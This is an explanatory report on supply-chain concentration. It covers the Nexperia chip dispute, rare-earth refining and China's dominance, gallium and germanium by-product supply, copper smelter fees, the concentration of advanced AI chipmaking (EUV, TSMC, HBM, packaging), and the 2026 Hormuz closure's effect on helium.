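### The dispute over Nexperia

Nexperia grew out of the chip division of the Dutch electronics company Philips and is based in Nijmegen. It makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips, some of which sell for a fraction of a cent. In 2024 it had revenue of $2.06 billion, more than half from the car industry. It produces wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, bought the company between 2018 and 2020.

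In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to the firms on it. On 29 September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any subsidiary more than half owned by a firm on the list, including Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister took control of major decisions at Nexperia under a rarely used law on the availability of goods. *Europe's chip crisis* (2026), by the law firm CMS, explains that the ministry feared the company would move its knowledge and production capacity to China. Other members of Nexperia's board suspected the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, of favouring his other companies. On 1 October they went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, which suspended Zhang that day and put Wingtech's shares under independent administration.

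China responded on 4 October by banning exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants. A Chinese professor exaggerated when telling Reuters that the Dutch "only took over an office building", because the Dutch side kept the European wafer plants. But carmakers can't use a wafer until someone has cut it up and packaged the chips.

The effects reached car factories in less than a month. Honda stopped its plant at Celaya in Mexico in late October, and in November it told investors to expect a loss of about 110,000 vehicles in North America. Nissan cut production of its Rogue, a best-selling SUV, and Bosch reduced working hours. Reuters reports that Bosch and three other large suppliers were days from halting some production when China let some exports resume after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. No reliable worldwide count of the lost vehicles exists, but Honda's loss,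 among the largest of any carmaker, was only about 1% of the industry's total in 2021.

The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November 2025, but the court's measures stayed in force, and in February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run. By then the company had split in two. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) describes how the Chinese subsidiary could no longer get wafers from Europe and the Dutch headquarters could no longer use the packaging plants in China.

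Both halves have since been looking for replacements. The Chinese side began searching for wafers in the last quarter of 2025, introduced a new type with Chinese manufacturers around the end of March 2026, and reached early production in July and August. Its head expects the three main product lines to be fully Chinese by the end of the year, though he has an interest in sounding confident. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and at outside contractors. Rebuilding a missing production step has taken most of a year or longer for some of the simplest chips on the market.

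Nexperia's owners and managers have gone to court in China and the Netherlands. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and in August the court there froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets. In early November Nexperia sued Wingtech and others in the Netherlands for $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Nexperia accuses them of building a separate supply chain in China that competes with its own. Wingtech rejects the claim and complains that the court-appointed managers discriminate against Chinese investors, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

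On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. Wingtech says the fines for disobeying could reach €300 million. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the court-appointed officials in charge of Nexperia may now seek investors for a minority or majority stake in the company. Wingtech says they proposed leaving it with Nexperia's Chinese companies and only a minority stake in the rest, but the officials deny that they want to divide Nexperia. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no force in China. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of the year.

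### Were the chips really scarce?

Nexperia had only about 5% of the world market for discrete silicon chips in cars, according to Hazarika. A discrete chip performs one simple function, such as switching a current. Infineon, STMicroelectronics and several other companies make equivalent parts to common industry standards. If Nexperia had disappeared, its rivals together would have had to produce about 5% more to replace its output. On this view, the world had enough diodes, or nearly enough, and factories stopped because carmakers kept too little stock and took too long to approve substitutes.

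The figure of 5% understates the problem, because it measures revenue and Nexperia's chips are unusually cheap. Hazarika notes that the company's share by number of chips is much higher, but gives no figure. If it were 20%, for instance, rivals would have had to make 25% more chips to replace the lost supply. Yole Group thinks that most of the parts are technically easy to replace and that the challenge is having enough capacity to make and package them. It also finds that few companies make certain low-voltage parts.

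The pattern of damage among carmakers helps decide between these explanations. A true scarcity would have hurt nearly all of them, as it did in 2021, when even Toyota eventually ran short. In 2025 the damage was uneven. Honda and Nissan lost production, while Volkswagen announced a substitute supplier within weeks. Yole Group believes Volkswagen could do this only because it had prepared a plan after the previous shortage. Nexperia's supply chain remained broken throughout 2026, yet CMS wrote in March of that year that car companies had found solutions. This suggests that slow approval and thin stocks caused most of the harm. The evidence is not conclusive, because China's full ban lasted only about five weeks, too short to show whether rival suppliers could have filled the gap for a year.

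The objection is largely right about the world supply of diodes, but the dependence can still cause harm. A carmaker can use only the parts it has approved for a particular circuit board. If Nexperia's is the only one, the carmaker has a single supplier until it has tested and approved another part, however many companies sell something similar. So for a few months Nexperia was a chokepoint for certain products, though not for the diode market as a whole. A manufacturer can remove this kind of chokepoint fairly cheaply by approving a second supplier in advance and keeping enough stock to last until deliveries start. It can do much less about a material that comes almost entirely from one country, because there may be no second supplier to approve.

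## Why is so much mineral refining done in China?

China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 but mined only 60% of them, according to the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*, a report from April 2026. The magnet rare earths are neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium, the four metals used in the strongest permanent magnets. A new supplier is harder to find for these metals than for diodes, where a carmaker can usually approve another maker's within months. Only a handful of plants outside China separate the metals on an industrial scale, partly because the separation is unusually hard.

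### How refiners separate the rare earths

Each rare earth in the main series has one more electron than the element before it. *Processing the ores of rare-earth elements* (McNulty, Hazen and Park, 2022) explains that the extra electrons sit far from the outer ones that take part in chemical reactions, so the elements behave almost identically in water. Their ions shrink by only just over 1% at each step along the series. In 1907 the French chemist Georges Urbain needed 15,000 successive crystallisations to separate lutetium from its neighbour ytterbium. Industry used ion-exchange resins in the 1950s and switched to solvent extraction in the 1960s (McNulty et al., 2022). Solvent extraction is still the standard method.

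A typical deposit contains only 2–4% rare earths, according to Chemistry World, so the mine first grinds the ore and uses froth to float the valuable minerals away from the rest. These minerals are tough, so the plant has to crack them, for example by roasting them at nearly 1,000°C. It then dissolves the metals out with strong acid, a step called leaching. After removing impurities such as iron and thorium, the plant has a solution of all the rare earths mixed together.

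To separate the rare earths, the plant stirs the solution with kerosene that contains an extractant, a compound that binds rare-earth ions. When the stirring stops, the kerosene floats to the top, carrying slightly more of the heavier elements than of the lighter ones. Acid then strips the metals back into water, and the plant repeats the process. Each metal ion that enters the kerosene releases hydrogen ions into the water. The added acidity hinders further extraction, so the plant has to keep adding alkali.

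The number of repetitions depends on the separation factor, β, which measures how strongly the extractant prefers one element to another. If the water contains neodymium and praseodymium in the ratio R, the kerosene takes them up in the ratio βR. The number of ideal stages needed to get from one ratio to another is

n = ln(R<sub>end</sub> / R<sub>start</sub>) / ln β

For neodymium and praseodymium, β is only about 1.5. Going from equal amounts to 99.9% neodymium means reaching a ratio of about 1,000 to 1, which takes 17 stages, and purifying the praseodymium equally well takes another 17. The total of 34 is a theoretical minimum for a circuit from which no product is drawn off. Working circuits need several times as many stages, and every other pair of neighbouring elements needs its own circuit, so a full plant has hundreds of stages. A flowchart from Econofact (2025) links this many stages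 to heavy use of acids and to mostly inorganic waste that does not break down. Magnet makers use neodymium and praseodymium together, so refiners often skip separating them and sell the mixture as NdPr.

The refinery produces an oxide powder, which is good enough for glass or catalysts but not for magnets. Another plant turns the oxide into metal, usually by passing a current through molten salt. An alloy maker melts the metal with iron and boron, casts it into thin flakes and mills them to a fine powder. The magnet maker presses the powder into shape, heats it until the grains fuse (sintering), then cuts, coats and magnetises the piece. According to the IEA, rare earths trade much like other commodities up to the metal stage, but magnets are made to each customer's requirements.

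### Light and heavy rare earths

Chemists divide the rare earths into light and heavy elements, though they disagree about a few in the middle. Neodymium and praseodymium are light, and they give a magnet its basic strength. Dysprosium and terbium are heavy, and small amounts of them keep a magnet from losing its strength in a hot motor. These two heavy elements are also much more expensive. Neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) oxide sold for an average of $69 a kilogram in 2025, according to *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), a data sheet from the US Geological Survey (USGS). *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) lists 2025 prices of $239 a kilogram for dysprosium oxide and $1,010 for terbium oxide.

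The light rare earths come mostly from hard rock, at mines such as Bayan Obo in northern China, Mountain Pass in California and Mount Weld in Australia. Most of the heavy ones come from soft clays in southern China and Myanmar, where rare-earth ions cling loosely to the surface of the clay. Miners can wash the ions out with a salt solution, without crushing or roasting the clay. This is cheap, but pumping the solution straight into a hillside can poison soil and groundwater. Myanmar mined over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, according to the IEA, and sends its material to China for refining.

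A mining company cannot choose which rare earths its ore contains. The ore at Mountain Pass yields about five kilograms of cerium and lanthanum for every kilogram of NdPr. At 2025 prices, those five kilograms of oxide would sell for about $7 if there were buyers, compared with $69 for the NdPr. Tommee Larochelle, an engineer who designs separation plants, told Chemistry World that many of his clients want to sell only the four magnet metals, and that the others have a negative value. The industry calls this the basket problem. It favours refiners with nearby customers for the cheap metals, such as glass polishers and catalyst makers.

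### Gallium and germanium as by-products

Gallium depends even more on demand for something else. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, puts the average gallium content of bauxite at 50 parts per million, or 50 grams per tonne. World output of gallium can be written as

output = bauxite processed × gallium content × share recovered

A higher gallium price has almost no effect on the amount of bauxite processed. The 900 tonnes of gallium produced in 2025 would have been worth about $520 million at American import prices. The year's 150 million tonnes of alumina would have been worth about $88 billion. Gallium therefore adds about 0.6% to the industry's sales, so nobody will build an alumina refinery to get it. Geology fixes the gallium content of bauxite, so a higher price can increase output mainly by leading refiners to recover a larger share. Miners dug up 440 million tonnes of bauxite, containing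 about 22,000 tonnes of gallium, and refiners recovered about 4% of that gallium.

Gallium output could in principle grow a great deal without any new mines. Akimitsu cites a 2016 estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current production. Output has risen by more than 40% since 2023 alone, so the remaining potential is probably smaller. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* quotes William Oplinger, the head of the aluminium company Alcoa, as saying that Alcoa had known for years that it could extract gallium, and could do so at more refineries if the economics supported it.

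So far, recovering gallium has mostly not been economic outside China. China produced 93 million of the world's 150 million tonnes of alumina in 2025, according to *Bauxite and Alumina* (Merrill, 2026). If every country recovered gallium at the same rate, China would also produce 62% of the gallium, but it produces 99%. Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016, and Akimitsu attributes all three exits to cheaper Chinese gallium. Chinese output rose from 621 tonnes in 2023 (USGS, 2025) to 900 tonnes in 2025, which shows that by-product supply can grow quickly where the recovery equipment already exists. But Chinese plants could produce 1,600 tonnes a year, and anyone thinking of building a plant elsewhere has to worry that they will produce that much.

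Germanium comes from the residues of zinc refining and from the ash of certain coals. Its average price in Europe rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). The owner of a Tennessee zinc mine whose ore contains germanium closed it in November 2023 because of low zinc prices and rising costs, and the higher germanium price was not enough to reopen it.

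### How concentrated is refining?

For rare earths, China's share rises at each step towards the finished product. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% and made 94% of sintered magnets. Its lead in magnets is fairly recent. In 2005 China and Japan each made about half of the world's sintered magnets, but Japan's share has since fallen to about 5%.

China's share of refining fell slightly in 2025 but remained very high, at 85%, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). The share fell as Malaysia increased its output and new plants started up in the United States. The often-quoted figure of "over 90%" is therefore out of date.

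Refining of other minerals, by contrast, became more concentrated. Excluding rare earths, the largest refining country's average share rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to the IEA. That country is Indonesia for nickel and China for the other main energy minerals. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, puts China's share at 94% for battery-grade graphite, 76% for refined cobalt, 74% for lithium and 47% for copper. It also reports that Chinese-owned companies control about 75% of Indonesia's nickel refining capacity, so national shares can understate how much Chinese firms control.

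China mines only 2–8% of the world's copper, cobalt and nickel ore and imports much of what it refines. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* puts China's share of world imports of metal ores, slag and ash at 64% by value.

### Is geology the cause?

If refining were concentrated in a few countries because the ore is, the deposits should be about as concentrated as the refineries. Akimitsu tests this by calculating the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of concentration, by country for reserves (deposits that companies could mine profitably at current prices with current technology), mining and refining. The last row of the table gives rare-earth figures corrected with newer data.

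| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |
| Rare earths, corrected | 3,790 | 5,054 | 7,225 |

The mining and reserves figures for rare earths match the country data in Johnston, a data sheet from February 2026. The reserves figure is now out of date, because on 27 May 2026 the USGS cut its estimate of Brazil's reserves from 21 to 11 million tonnes (USGS, *Revision History for U.S. Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*, 2026). This raises China's share of world reserves from 52% to 59%, and the index from 3,394 to about 3,790. The refining figure of 8,100 is the square of a 90% share in 2024, and at 85% it would be 7,225. Both changes narrow the gap between reserves and refining, but refining is still almost twice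 as concentrated by this measure.

The official data have gaps. The USGS gives no reserves figure for India, and adding the 7.2 million tonnes that the IEA reports would lower the corrected reserves index to about 3,230. China's mining figure is its official quota, so it excludes illegal production. Myanmar, the largest source of heavy rare earths, has no reserves figure, so the test provides little evidence about dysprosium and terbium. Geology may matter more for those two, because miners have so far worked suitable clays on a large scale in only a few places.

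Reserves also depend partly on economics. A deposit is more likely to count as a reserve if a nearby refinery will buy the ore, so China's refineries probably increase the country's measured reserves. If so, the ore itself is even more widely spread than the index suggests, which strengthens Akimitsu's conclusion that the concentration of refining was built. The separation between ore and refining is clearest for cobalt. Congo has half of the reserves and China has 1.3%, but most of the refining is in China. The index doesn't show this because it measures how concentrated each stage is, not whether the same country leads at both.

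Geology gave China a head start in rare earths. The Bayan Obo mine also produces iron, and iron sales pay for much of the digging, so its rare earths were cheap from the beginning. But this doesn't explain why ore from California went to China for refining.

### The decline of Mountain Pass

Prospectors looking for uranium found the Mountain Pass deposit in 1949, and the company later known as Molycorp began mining it in the early 1950s. Demand rose sharply in the mid-1960s, when makers of colour televisions needed europium for the red in their screens. For about twenty years the mine supplied most of the world's rare earths, and Molycorp separated them on site.

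Chinese producers expanded rapidly in the 1980s and had overtaken the United States by the early 1990s, and prices fell. Mountain Pass also had a waste problem. Its ore contains some thorium and uranium, and the pipeline carrying waste water to evaporation ponds in the desert leaked repeatedly. Molycorp stopped separating rare earths in 1998 after a series of spills, and mining ended in 2002.

A new company, also called Molycorp, bought the site in 2008. Rare-earth prices soared in 2010 and 2011, when China cut its exports, and Molycorp spent more than $1 billion on a modern plant designed to recycle its water and chemicals. Prices then collapsed, and Molycorp struggled to bring the plant up to its planned output. The company went bankrupt in 2015 with debts of about $1.7 billion.

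In 2017 a group of investors bought the mine for $20.5 million and founded MP Materials. A Chinese rare-earth company, Shenghe Resources, had a minority stake and bought the output. The mine reopened, but it shipped its concentrate to China for separation. By 2020 the United States was the second-largest producer of rare-earth ore, but it separated almost none of it. In 2021, according to Johnston, it mined 42,400 tonnes and produced only about 120 tonnes of separated compounds.

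Environmental rules, which people often blame for the loss of Mountain Pass, played a part in 1998 but are a poor explanation for its failure in 2015. By then the plant met modern standards, and it failed because of low prices and technical trouble.

### Why refining moved to China and stayed

For years many Chinese producers paid little for the environmental damage they caused, which lowered their costs. But Malaysia, Estonia and France all have rare-earth refineries, so stricter rules do not make refining impossible. When China cracked down on polluting rare-earth clay mines in its south during the 2010s, much of the mining moved to Myanmar, but the refining stayed in China. Weak regulation seems to explain the location of the mines better than the location of the refineries.

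China's industrial policy for rare earths started well before the current quotas. In the 1970s Xu Guangxian, a chemist at Peking University, developed a theory of multistage extraction that let engineers calculate the design of a separation circuit with much less trial and error. The knowledge spread quickly through Chinese factories. From 1985 the government refunded taxes on rare-earth exports, and it later restricted foreign ownership of mines and refineries.

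China introduced mining quotas in 2006, and after 2016 the state concentrated them in six large groups, and later in two. Quotas limit production, so they can't have made China the largest refiner, which it already was in 2006. Export limits may have helped the magnet industry, though, because they kept the metals cheaper inside China than abroad until 2015, which gave magnet makers a reason to produce there. The IEA also lists cheap energy, preferential access to land and research grants among the government's support.

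It is hard to tell how much of China's success came from policy. Akimitsu cites studies of other industries where the gains outlasted the subsidies, including the steel, shipbuilding and chemical industries that South Korea promoted in the 1970s. These studies show that a government can build a lasting industry, but they do not measure the effect of China's support for refining.

Higher costs elsewhere help keep refining where it is. According to the IEA, refineries outside the dominant country cost between 20% and more than 150% more to build, because equipment and construction are more expensive. They also cost about 50% more to run, mainly because energy and raw materials cost more.

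Suppose a Chinese refinery cost $500 million to build, which adds $50 million a year in financing costs, and costs $100 million a year to run. It needs $150 million in annual sales to break even. A new plant elsewhere that costs twice as much to build and 50% more to run needs $250 million for the same output. The gap widens in a price war, because the Chinese owner has already paid for the plant and can keep it open as long as sales cover the $100 million in running costs, 40% of what the new plant needs.

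Final customers could afford the difference, since the rare earths in a car cost so little. But the newcomer sells to magnet makers, for whom rare earths are a large expense, and a magnet maker that pays extra for secure supply may lose orders to one that doesn't. Financing is also difficult because lenders want to see long-term orders before a refinery is built, while customers want to test its product before they order. A new Chinese refinery has plenty of buyers nearby, since China accounts for almost 60% of world demand for magnet rare earths.

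Shortages of equipment and skills add to the delay. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* lists equipment that few companies outside China make, including separation cells, alloy casting machines and magnet presses. Some of it takes several years to arrive. The report also finds gaps in basic knowledge, including data on how each element divides between water and solvent. Without this knowledge, a plant with the right tanks can still spend months producing impure oxide.

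Patents are a weaker explanation. General Motors and Japan's Sumitomo Special Metals invented the neodymium magnet separately in the early 1980s, so American and Japanese companies held the early patents. General Motors sold its magnet business, Magnequench, in 1995 to investors that included two Chinese companies, and production in Indiana had ended by the mid-2000s. Patents are now more of an obstacle to newcomers. Many cover grain boundary diffusion, in which the maker coats a finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heats it so that the metal seeps between the grains. Magnets made this way need less of the metal. The IEA finds only one supplier of the equipment outside China, and its price is reportedly more than ten times higher.

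The evidence suggests that cheap ore, state support and lax environmental enforcement brought refining to China, and that scale, low costs and experience now keep it there. Stricter Chinese environmental rules alone would therefore probably not bring refining back to other countries, because they would do little about the cost of equipment or the shortage of engineers.

### The collapse of smelter fees

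Copper refining is going through a similar shift. A mine usually sells its copper concentrate to a smelter at a discount, which serves as the smelter's fee for turning it into metal. Large mines and smelters negotiate a benchmark fee every year. It was $80 per tonne of concentrate in 2024, $21.25 in 2025 and zero in 2026, the lowest ever. The drop since 2024 cuts annual revenue by $80 million for a smelter that handles a million tonnes a year. In one-off deals, fees have been negative since 2024, so smelters in effect pay a premium for concentrate instead of getting a discount. Zinc and lead fees have also turned negative.

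There are too many copper smelters for the available concentrate. China accounts for more than 90% of the growth in copper smelting since 2005, and its share of world capacity has risen from about 15% to 50%, according to the IEA. Smelters there still run at around 85% of capacity, while those elsewhere have fallen below 70%. Many smelters now depend on income from by-products, whose prices vary more than the negotiated fees for processing concentrate.

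If smelters outside China close, production of tellurium and germanium there will fall along with that of copper, zinc and lead. Tellurium comes mostly from copper and lead processing, and much of the world's germanium passes through zinc smelters. A government that wants its own supply of germanium may therefore have to keep an unprofitable zinc smelter open.

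## How concentrated is advanced chipmaking, and which materials does it need?

A single company often carries out a whole step of advanced chipmaking, whereas China's hold on refining comes from many plants under one government.

Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU from late 2024, has two processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) and 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of the cost to memory, $1,100 to packaging and less than $1,000 to the processor dies.

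### Designing the chip

Nvidia owns no fab. Its engineers use specialised software to arrange the B200's 208 billion transistors, and three companies (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) have 74% of the market for this software, according to Akimitsu. A new competitor would need confidential data from the foundries, because the software has to predict how a particular manufacturing process will behave. It would also have to persuade customers to take a large risk, since they may discover a design error only months later, when the first chips fail.

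Nvidia's share depends on the measure. Akimitsu estimates it at about 86% of AI accelerators, while Epoch AI estimates it at just over 60% of the computing capacity of all AI chips sold. Google and Amazon, which design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, probably account for much of the difference. They could enter the market because they were their own first customers. Other rivals have to win over developers who have been writing software for Nvidia's chips since 2007.

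### Why does only one company make EUV machines?

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print on a wafer in one exposure is roughly

smallest feature = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good conditions. The best older machines use ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, so they can print features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with an NA of only 0.33, they can print features of about 12 nanometres. A fab can get finer patterns from the older machines by splitting one layer into several exposures, but this takes more steps and causes more errors.

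EUV light is hard to make and even harder to steer. A generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and a laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma so hot that it gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, smooth to a fraction of a nanometre, but still reflects only about 70% of the light. After 11 reflections, about 2% is left. The wafer also has to move quickly under the beam and stop within about a nanometre of the right place.

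The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Research on EUV began in the 1980s, and chipmakers first used it in mass production around 2019. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that led the lithography market into the 1990s, also worked on EUV but gave up before they had a product to sell. ASML continued with help from its customers Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which agreed in 2012 to buy shares in the company and pay for some of its research. In 2013, ASML bought Cymer, which developed the light source. It gets its mirrors from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, two German companies whose components no other supplier can match.

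A large company or a government could afford to develop a rival to ASML's EUV machines. ASML spent more than €6 billion developing EUV and sold 44 machines in 2024, for about €190 million each. If a rival spent the same amount and sold 22 machines a year for ten years, development would add about €27 million to the cost of each. But the rival would also need suppliers comparable to Zeiss and Trumpf, and ASML needed about two decades to make the parts work together reliably.

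### Making the processor

TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes the B200's processor dies. Epoch AI estimates that each die measures about 800 square millimetres, that a finished wafer costs $17,000, and that about 60% of the dies work. About 65 dies fit on a wafer, so 39 would work, at a cost of about $440 each. At a new foundry where only 20% worked, each working die would cost about $1,300. Nvidia could easily pay that for a chip that sells for around $30,000. The greater problem is that a fab would produce only a third as many accelerators as it would if 60% of the dies worked.

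High yields are hard to achieve because small errors add up over so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps ruins one die in a thousand, 37% of the dies survive, compared with 90% if each step ruins one in ten thousand. Engineers find most of these faults by running large numbers of wafers, which is easier for a foundry that already has customers.

TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. IDC (2026) expects TSMC to have a smaller share, 44%, in 2026 because IDC's wider definition of the market includes companies that make chips of their own design. TSMC's share alone adds about 5,260 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) under the first definition and about 1,940 under the second.

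Both figures include mature chips, and TSMC's lead is larger in advanced ones. Akimitsu says Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced processors, but that figure comes from a 2021 report and is probably too high now, because TSMC has since started making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre chips on the market before TSMC did. But those chips were for laptops and phones, so they don't show that either company could replace TSMC as a maker of large AI accelerators.

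### Memory and packaging

To make HBM, a manufacturer grinds memory dies thinner than a human hair, stacks 8 or 12 of them, and connects them through thousands of tiny holes filled with copper. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer has a 1% chance of failing, 89% of 12-layer stacks work, but at 5%, only 54% do. Even Samsung, for decades the largest memory maker, needed well over a year to get its 12-layer stacks approved by Nvidia.

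Only three companies supply HBM in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%.

The last step joins the memory to the processor. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, so TSMC places the dies side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with very fine wiring, and mounts the interposer on a base. TSMC calls the method CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate", and does about 90% of this kind of packaging. A rival would need similar equipment. It would also need customers' trust, because a packaging mistake ruins memory and processors that have already cost thousands of dollars.

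### The HHI gradient

Akimitsu calculated the HHI for each of these steps, along with cloud computing and the use of AI models, as of July 2026. The last column shows how many equal-sized suppliers would give the same HHI.

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
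| Design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration is lowest among the AI companies that get most of the public attention and rises towards the physical inputs. This is clearly right for the steps in the table. The memory figure matches Counterpoint Research's shares for the end of 2025. Using the shares for the second quarter of 2026 lowers it to about 3,910, which does not change the order of the steps.

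Minerals fit the pattern less consistently. Gallium fits it well, at 9,804, but copper mining scores only 1,206, close to the 1,150 for the use of AI models. Akimitsu also calculates the scores by country for minerals and by firm for most other steps. When frontier models are grouped by their developer's country, they score about 5,540 in 2026, higher than the 5,054 for rare-earth mining, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. The figure for model use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, so it excludes people who use a chatbot through its own app.

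A high score is also a poor guide to who can charge high prices. ASML has no competitor in EUV, yet its gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs) is only a little over half. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, which does have competitors, keeps about 80% of the B200's price. ASML sells to a handful of very large chipmakers that can bargain hard, and Akimitsu acknowledges that a high market share may not give a seller power over prices when its buyers are powerful. That bargaining power would not protect chipmakers from a cutoff, because even the largest has nowhere else to get an EUV machine.

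The index also doesn't track shortages. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then added capacity, and the shortage eased without any new supplier. Memory became the main limit during 2025, and by May 2026 all three HBM makers had sold nearly everything they could produce. Over the same period, the index for HBM fell because Samsung was catching up. The memory shortage also affected ordinary products.

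Processor wafers limited AI chip production less than high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging did in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity in those years, so they could outbid phone and computer makers for more. They couldn't do the same for HBM or CoWoS because AI companies were already buying most of the supply. So even when one supplier dominates a production step, AI companies can still get more capacity if other customers also use it. Epoch AI expects less of this capacity to be available as AI chips move to newer processes.

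### Do AI chips run on rare earths?

An accelerator is mostly silicon and copper and contains very little rare-earth material. Tungsten connects the transistors to the wiring above them, a thin layer of tantalum keeps the copper from leaking into its surroundings, and solder made mostly of tin joins the dies to the base. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) lists tungsten, tantalum and tin as essential to chipmaking and points out that some of the ore comes from mines with forced and child labour.

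Advanced processors and the parts around them can contain traces of rare earths. Some chipmakers put a few atomic layers of lanthanum in their transistors, and the small ceramic capacitors around the processor often contain a little yttrium or dysprosium. But most of the rare earths that AI depends on are in chip factories and data centres.

| Material | Use | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Tungsten | Contacts between transistors and wiring | Accelerator |
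| Cerium | Polishing powder that flattens the wafer between layers | Factory |
| Yttrium | Coatings that protect etching chambers from corrosive plasma | Factory |
| Neodymium and other magnet rare earths | Motors that position wafers; disk drives | Factory and data centre |
| Gallium | Efficient power chips; lasers for optical links | Data centre |
| Germanium | Core of optical fibre, where it helps to keep the light inside | Data centre |

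Akimitsu separates inputs to chips (gallium, silicon and tungsten) from inputs to power and data centres (rare earths, copper, cobalt and graphite). The distinction is useful, but some materials are in the wrong group. Gallium is used in power chips and lasers, while the accelerator's circuits are made of silicon. Rare earths are listed under power and data centres, but no advanced fab could run for long without them.

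How soon a shortage would be felt depends on where the material is used. A fab uses up cerium powder every day and has to renew its yttrium coatings as they wear, so it would have trouble once its stocks ran out. A shortage of magnets would delay new machines but leave existing ones running. Without gallium or germanium, existing data centres would keep running, but new ones would take longer to build because power supplies and optical links would run short.

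Cerium is probably the least worrying of these materials, since it is the rare earth that many refiners struggle to sell. Yttrium is more worrying, and the IEA ranks it with gallium, tungsten and germanium among the minerals most exposed to supply problems. China mines 79% of the world's tungsten, according to Akimitsu, and tungsten prices rose sixfold between early 2025 and April 2026. But a tungsten film 100 nanometres thick covering a whole wafer weighs about 0.14 grams, so even at $1,000 a kilogram the metal would cost about 14 cents, on a wafer worth $17,000.

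### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Chipmakers also depend on materials that pass through places with no chip industry. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Shipments of crude oil and similar liquids through the strait fell from 16.1 million barrels a day to 1.9 million in March, according to *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026). Qatar shipped no liquefied natural gas out of the Gulf until 10 May.

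The closure also held up Qatar's helium. Some natural gas contains helium, which a plant can collect when it cools the rest of the gas into a liquid. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers during processing, among other things. As with gallium, the supply depends on another industry's output and on equipment to recover it. *Estimating the cascading global impacts of gas disruptions in Qatar* (2026) notes that Australia exports a great deal of natural gas but has no equipment to capture the helium in it.

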